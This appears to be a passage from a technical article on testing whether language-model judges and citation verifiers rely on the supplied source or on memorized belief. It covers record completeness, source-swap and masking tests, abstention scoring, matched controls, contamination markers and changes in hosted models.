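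This result is strange even for closed-book judgement, because the models accepted 54% of the invalid references but only 30% of the valid ones. Reversing every verdict would have raised their average accuracy to 62%. The choice of references may explain this. The audit's manual checks covered citations that an automatic search had failed to match, and many of the valid ones took extensive searching to confirm. The invalid ones included garbled titles of well-known papers, such as a wrong title for AugMix that appeared in 16 papers. If the test drew on these citations, the valid references would have looked less familiar than the invalid ones, and a model relying on familiarity would have done worse than chance.

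### When search returns conflicting pages

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence on search, though their questions concern rapidly changing facts, not citations. With search, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, but both models still got about a third of the questions wrong.

To find out why, the researchers checked whether each failed search had returned the pages needed to answer the question. They then reran the model with only those pages and, if it answered correctly, once more with the other search results added. If it then answered incorrectly, the extra pages must have caused the error.

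For these two models, using the evidence was a bigger problem than finding it, mainly because other pages distracted them. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a page from before February 2024 lists two people as tied for the most Album of the Year wins, with four each, which is no longer true. Choosing the newest page isn't a safe rule, because an unreliable site can republish the old claim under a new date.

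A model checking whether a paper can still be relied on could face the same problem. Its search might return the paper, years of favourable news coverage and a one-paragraph retraction notice. The model has to recognize that the notice outweighs everything else.

### How much should a missing entry count?

The damaged RFC record led judges to accept outdated documents, while the database searches led models to reject genuine papers. In both cases the models treated a missing entry as a definite answer. A missing entry should count for more when the record is more complete.

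The calculation works as it does for a reference that a model doesn't recognize. If a database lists a share c of genuine works and no fabricated ones, a missing entry multiplies the odds of fabrication by

1 / (1 − c)

The table applies this to a list in which 2% of the references are fabricated.

| Genuine works in the database | Factor for a missing entry | Chance that a missing reference is fabricated |
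|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 80% | 5 | 9% |
| 95% | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 100 | 67% |

Even if the database lists 95% of genuine works, most of the references missing from it are genuine. Searching several databases helps less than one might expect, because an obscure thesis is likely to be missing from all of them.

If a document is not listed in a record of replaced documents, that is evidence that it is still in force. When the record lists a share r of all replacements, the document's absence multiplies the odds of replacement by 1 − r. A judge that is 90% sure from the texts that a document has been replaced has odds of 9 to 1. If the record omits half of all replacements, as in Shah and colleagues' test, the document's absence lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, and the judge should still be 82% sure that it has been replaced. If the record were 99% complete, the odds would fall to 0.09 to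 1, a probability of about 8%, and the judge should accept that the document is in force.

A model can't make this adjustment without information about how complete the record is, which a plain "in force" or "no match" doesn't provide. A verifier should therefore distinguish between a record that matches the reference, a record that contradicts it, a search that found nothing and a search that failed. When a search finds nothing, the verdict should normally be "uncertain", followed by a further check. Kim and colleagues recommend the same when a paper is missing from only one database.

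Gaps in the records given to a model tend to involve recent sources, because bibliographic databases take time to add new papers and a list of amendments may lag behind the latest changes. The model's stored knowledge is weakest for the same period, so the newest sources are the most likely to be missing from both.

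## Which tests show whether a verdict rests on the source or on stored belief?

On most ordinary references, a model that reads the source and one that relies on stored knowledge give the same verdict. To tell them apart, a test needs cases where the two should disagree. The basic method is to change either the source's text or its name, keep the other fixed, and see which change alters the verdict.

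When a model rates a paper in *The Lancet* as reliable, two changes can test whether the rating rests on the paper's text or the journal's name. Deleting the control group from the text, with the journal's name left in place, should lower a rating based on the text. If the rating is based on the name, it should fall when the unaltered text is attributed to an invented journal, such as the *Journal of Ward Practice*. If both changes lower the rating, the model uses both, and the sizes of the drops give a rough idea of how much each counts.

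### Two conditions for a valid judge

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply this idea to judge models. A valid judge should keep its verdict after an edit that doesn't matter to the question and change it after an edit that does. They measure the two conditions separately:

S = share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged

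R = share of relevant edits that change the verdict

A judge that gives every text the same score has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, but a study that reports only S or only R can make one of them look perfect, and averaging S and R gives 0.5 for both judges.

Chen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Thresholds were set so that each judge had an S of at least 0.90. The averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning the judges were steady but missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. All seven were small or low-cost models, so stronger ones may do better.

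The researchers write that earlier work on judges measured only S. This is a fair description of most research on judges' biases, but it is a little too strong overall, since studies that plant faults in a text, such as *Time to REFLECT*, in effect measure R.

Whether an edit is relevant depends on the question, so anyone running a source swap should settle the question's wording before deciding which result counts as a failure.

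### The tests and their confounds

In the table, "source" means any text, record or audit in the prompt. For a bare reference, it means the wording of the reference.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Expected if the verdict rests on the source | Expected if it rests on stored belief | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the content | Page text present or absent | Web address and question | Verdict changes or becomes "uncertain" | Verdict stays the same | The page may simply confirm the site's reputation |
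| Swap the publisher | Publisher's name | Text and its position | Verdict stays the same | Verdict follows the name | The name may be fair evidence |
| Invent a publisher | Known or invented name | Text | Verdict stays the same | The known name's advantage or penalty disappears | Words in the invented name suggest a subject or quality |
| Use real and fake works from both sides of the cutoff | Publication date | Field, types of error and prompt | Equal accuracy in both periods | Lower accuracy after the cutoff | Newer works are also less widely cited |
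| Ask for the authors, given the title | Whether the model recalls the paper | Prompt used for the verdicts | Model accepts recalled and unrecalled papers equally often | Model accepts mainly the papers it recalls | A model can know a paper without knowing its authors |
| Date the same citation before and after its replacement | Date in the question | Citation and documents | Model accepts the earlier date and rejects the later one | Same verdict at both dates | The model may remember when the replacement happened |
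| Add an audit report | Audit present or absent | Text and scoring rules | Verdict follows the audit | Verdict stays the same | The judge may follow a false audit too |
| Replace the reference answer | Right or wrong answer key | Question and answers to grade | Verdict follows the key | Verdict follows the model's own answer | An absurd key looks like a mistake |
| Mask identifying numbers | Document numbers visible or hidden | Titles and text | Same number of errors caught | Fewer errors caught | The titles may still identify the documents |

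Removing something from a prompt often changes more than the tester intended. *AuthorityBench* (2026) includes prompts for rating websites with and without their page text. One prompt without the text defines authority by the standing "of the domain itself", while one with the text adds "and its content" to that definition. If a model's ratings differed between these two prompts, either the page text or the changed definition could be the cause. A tester should use the same definition in both prompts.

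Kim and colleagues removed one field at a time from 150 HALLMARK references. Removing the title raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-positive rate from 14.5% to 50.0%, while removing the venue lowered it slightly. They conclude that the title provides most of the signal. That is plausible, but a careful checker might flag a reference simply because its title is missing. Substituting a real title from another paper would avoid this problem.

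An invented publisher has no reputation, but a model can still judge it by the words in its name. In a test by Eldifrawi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium credibility rating, partly because the site's name suggested that it specialized in UK immigration. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site's credibility as low. A tester should therefore use several invented names and first check how the model rates each name alone, without any text.

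Describing an unknown publisher by its credentials doesn't fully solve this either. Khan and colleagues found that models had strong preferences between outlets when the source names were swapped. They also replaced the names with facts such as the outlet's age. Models often rated an outlet's prestige differently depending on whether it was described as "K years old" or "established in year Y", although the two give the same information.

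Masking can show whether a judge recognizes a document by its number. In a pilot with 24 superseded internet standards, Shah and colleagues hid the document numbers but left the titles and abstracts. GPT-5.5 caught 22 of the outdated citations with the numbers hidden and 23 with them visible, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 20 with them hidden and 19 with them visible. These judges evidently didn't need the numbers, though they could still have recognized some of the titles.

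An audit test needs a false audit as well as a true one. In their clinical experiment, Ahmed and colleagues added scoring rules along with the audit. A better version would use the same rules throughout and give some texts an audit of a different text. Judges that followed the wrong audit would be relying on supplied material without checking it against the text.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

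Suppose a team collects 100 real and 100 fake references from well before a model's cutoff, and another 100 of each from after it. The model judges all 400 without tools. For comparison, the team scores a program that flags every reference as fake.

| Verifier | Period | Fakes flagged (of 100) | Real works flagged (of 100) | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Before cutoff | 80 | 10 | 70 points |
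| Model | After cutoff | 92 | 70 | 22 points |
| Program that flags everything | Before cutoff | 100 | 100 | 0 points |
| Program that flags everything | After cutoff | 100 | 100 | 0 points |

Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate gives the program a score of zero, because it treats real and fake works alike, while the model's score falls from 70 points to 22. Detection rate alone is misleading here, because the model's rises from 80% to 92% and the program's is higher in both periods.

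Each of the model's four rates comes from a sample of 100, so the loss is uncertain. If d₁ and f₁ are the detection and false-positive rates before the cutoff, and d₂ and f₂ the rates after it, the standard error of the loss is

SE = √{[d₁(1 − d₁) + f₁(1 − f₁) + d₂(1 − d₂) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / 100}

The standard error here is √[(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.074 + 0.21) / 100], or about 0.073. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 14 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from 34 to 62 points. The loss is clearly real, but an audit of this size could easily miss a loss of 10 points. Using four times as many references would halve the margin to 7 points.

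The program that flags everything also has a loss of zero, because it had no ability to begin with. An audit should therefore report the score for each period as well as the loss. The measure that Lee and colleagues use for judges given swapped reference answers has the same problem. It subtracts accuracy with the wrong reference from accuracy with the correct one. A judge that rejects every answer is right half the time with either reference, so its difference is zero, the same as a perfect judge's.

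Accuracy with the wrong reference is more informative. A judge that rejects everything would score 50%, while one that ignores the reference and knows the true answers would score 0%. A score well below 50%, such as Llama's 36% on science questions, therefore can't come from rejecting everything.

By this calculation, using HALLMARK's published rates, GPT-5.1 scores 43 points on papers from 2021–23 and 20 on papers from 2024–25, a loss of 23 points with an interval of roughly 15 to 30. The true loss may be larger because the recent set has a higher share of easy fakes. Kim and colleagues class 39% of its fakes as easy, compared with 24% in the main set, and most models catch nearly all of the easy ones.

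### What abstentions do to the result

Suppose the team repeats the invented audit and allows the model to answer "uncertain". The model's results for citations dated before the cutoff stay the same. For those dated after the cutoff, it flags 36 of the fakes, accepts 4 and abstains on 60. It flags 4 of the real works, accepts 16 and abstains on 80.

| How "uncertain" counts | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Difference | Loss from 70 points |
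|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 0 points |
| As valid | 36% | 4% | 32 points | 38 points |
| As a flag | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 58 points |

The same answers can show no loss, a moderate loss or a large one, depending on how abstentions are scored. With abstentions left out, the model seems as good as before, but it gave a verdict on only 60 of the 200 newer references. With so few verdicts, the confidence interval for the loss extends about 22 points on each side, so even the finding of no loss is weak.

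Which of the three methods is best depends on what happens to the uncertain references. Counting abstentions as flags reflects the workload when a person checks every uncertain reference, and counting them as valid shows how many fakes get through when nobody does. A report should give coverage, the share of references that received a verdict, along with the rates.

Kim and colleagues score abstentions in all three ways. Their program bibtex-updater detects 99% of bad references if abstentions are left out and 82% if they count as valid. HALLMARK's main results leave out the language models' abstentions but count bibtex-updater's as valid. This favours the models, although most abstain so rarely that it makes little difference.

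### Scoring the stated reason

A verifier can flag a bad citation for the wrong reason. If the citation lists the wrong authors but the verifier flags the page numbers, it has missed the error and might have flagged the correct citation too.

Shah and colleagues had judges choose a reason for each objection from a short list, and counted an objection as a catch only if the reason was that the document had been replaced. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 replaced documents from the citations alone, but identified only 11 as replaced. Counting every objection would have made it look as if the model remembered all 24 documents.

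The scoring rule also affects the results for correct answers. In the main experiment, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current document, but none of the objections was that the document had been replaced. Its false-positive rate is therefore 46% if any objection counts and zero if only that objection counts. The researchers suspect that the wording of the question prompted the objections, because it used the old document's title and the current document's title was sometimes different.

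Even a correct reason does not prove how the model reached its verdict, because it may have reached the verdict first and then picked the most likely reason from the list. Including correct answers that closely resemble the faulty ones in the test helps detect this.

### Matched controls

A matched control is a second case that differs from the first only in the feature under test. For each outdated citation, Shah and colleagues wrote a control with the same answer but changed the date in the question to one before the cited source was replaced. The citation is correct in the control, so a judge that compares dates should reject the original and accept the control.

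Qwen 2.5 32B, which was used only in the pilot, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about the same rate as the strongest judges. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 controls as outdated or not yet published. It was flagging old documents whatever the date, which the catch rate alone would not have shown. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms to 5. In the main experiment, no judge flagged more than 3 controls when it had both texts.

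Because the two versions form a pair, as they do in a source swap, the analysis can use the pairs whose verdicts differ. If the publisher's name has no effect, changed verdicts should be equally likely to move in either direction, and the chance that six all move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A small test can therefore be convincing if the effect is consistent, but it will miss a weak effect.

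Groups are hard to match completely. Shah and colleagues matched pairs of amended standards to pairs of replaced ones by date and title similarity, but later found that the two groups differed in how similar the old and new abstracts were. Among pairs with nearly identical titles, the median abstract similarity was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for amendments. Judges could have used this difference to tell the groups apart.

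The effects of date and subject are also easy to confuse. Models flagged more genuine references in HALLMARK's set from biomedicine and other areas of computer science than in its main set. Kim and colleagues traced most of the increase to the dates, because the models treated 2026 dates as impossible. With older references, the effect of subject was small or reversed for the better-calibrated models.

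An edit that seems neutral can also change the meaning. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without altering their claims, but it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Human readers judged that 67% of the first 46 padded items had changed in strength. After a program screened out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%. A tester who swaps publishers or rewrites articles should have people check a sample of the edited texts.

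It also helps to run a very simple program on the test. Chen and colleagues built one that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation. On four public sets of paired answers used to evaluate judges, it picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a similar program could separate real references from fake ones by their formatting, a model's good score would be weak evidence of its knowledge.

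### Test items that the model has memorized

A model may do well on a public test because its training data included the test. To detect this, testers mark the test file with strings of characters that appear nowhere else. A model that reproduces one of these markers has almost certainly seen the file. HALLMARK contains such markers, and none of the models reproduced one in the published results.

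This is weak evidence that the models weren't trained on the test. A model might have learned the references without the markers, or the prompts might not have led it to print one. Markers also show only whether a model was trained on the test file, not whether it learned about the genuine papers, which appear in many other places.

Keeping the labels secret offers limited protection if the items overlap with public ones. In HALLMARK's hidden set, 109 of the 244 bad references are altered versions of papers that appear correctly in the public sets. A verifier tuned on the public data could have learned those papers, so a good score on the hidden set wouldn't show that it can handle unfamiliar papers.

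### Hosted models that change

Hosted models can change over time, as the May and September results for two Claude models showed. Repeating a test on the same day measures only the randomness in the answers. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 three times on the same 150 references, its false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

Between May and September, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 78% to 92% and Opus 4.7's rose from 75% to 91%, on the same references and with the same prompt and settings.

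The simplest protection is to run the old and new references mixed together. To follow a model over time, a team can also rerun a fixed set of references at each date. If the results on that set change, the model or the service has probably changed.

It is better to compare scores than the wording of answers. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, an accidental repeat of 72 prompts produced 30 different replies but changed only one catch. The choice of items can matter much more than such a repeat. When given the incomplete record in the pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts alone. In the main experiment, it kept only 9 of 17, mostly because the two experiments removed different entries from the record.

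### Replacing items as cutoffs move

A test that uses recent papers goes out of date as newer models appear. HALLMARK's papers from 2024 and 2025 were too new for several of the models it tested to have seen, but Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026. For those models, the set now tests memory of older papers, so a good result would no longer show that they can handle papers they have never seen.

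Each reference therefore needs a date so that testers can sort the references separately for each model. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, came out on 7 October 2026, so a paper that first appeared in November is certainly too new for its training data. Papers from before October 2025, when its accuracy on financial facts began to decline, could reasonably form the older group. Leaving out the months in between gives a cleaner comparison, but users also need to know how the model does on papers from that period.

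The relevant date is when the paper first became public. A paper in a November journal issue may have been online as a preprint since spring. Testers also have to confirm very recent papers by hand more often, because databases can take weeks or months to add them.

The fabricated citations used in a test also need replacing. Once a company publishes a list of fabricated citations, as GPTZero did in January 2026, later models may learn from it that those references are fake. The models could then reject those references from memory without being any better at spotting new fakes.

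A comparison between periods should also include a model trained on papers from both. If that model also does worse on the newer papers, those papers may be harder. This isn't a perfect control, because the models can differ in other ways, but it helps separate the effect of the cutoff from the difficulty of the papers.

### When both explanations predict the same verdict

A model that correctly judges a famous source may be relying on memory or on the text it read. It could call a Reuters article reliable for either reason, and testing a thousand similar articles wouldn't show which. Tests need obscure sources, altered texts or sources that have changed, although models may handle these differently from ordinary ones.

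A model may recognize a text even when the name is hidden, as GPT-4o mini did in the peer-review experiment by Howell and colleagues. An unchanged verdict on an anonymous copy of a famous article is therefore poor evidence that the model judged only what it read.

The tests also measure averages. If verdicts follow the publisher's name in 30% of swapped pairs, that figure doesn't show whether a particular verdict depended on the name. Rerunning that case once without the name and once without the text may not show this either. If either is enough to produce the verdict, removing one at a time won't change it, even if the model used both.
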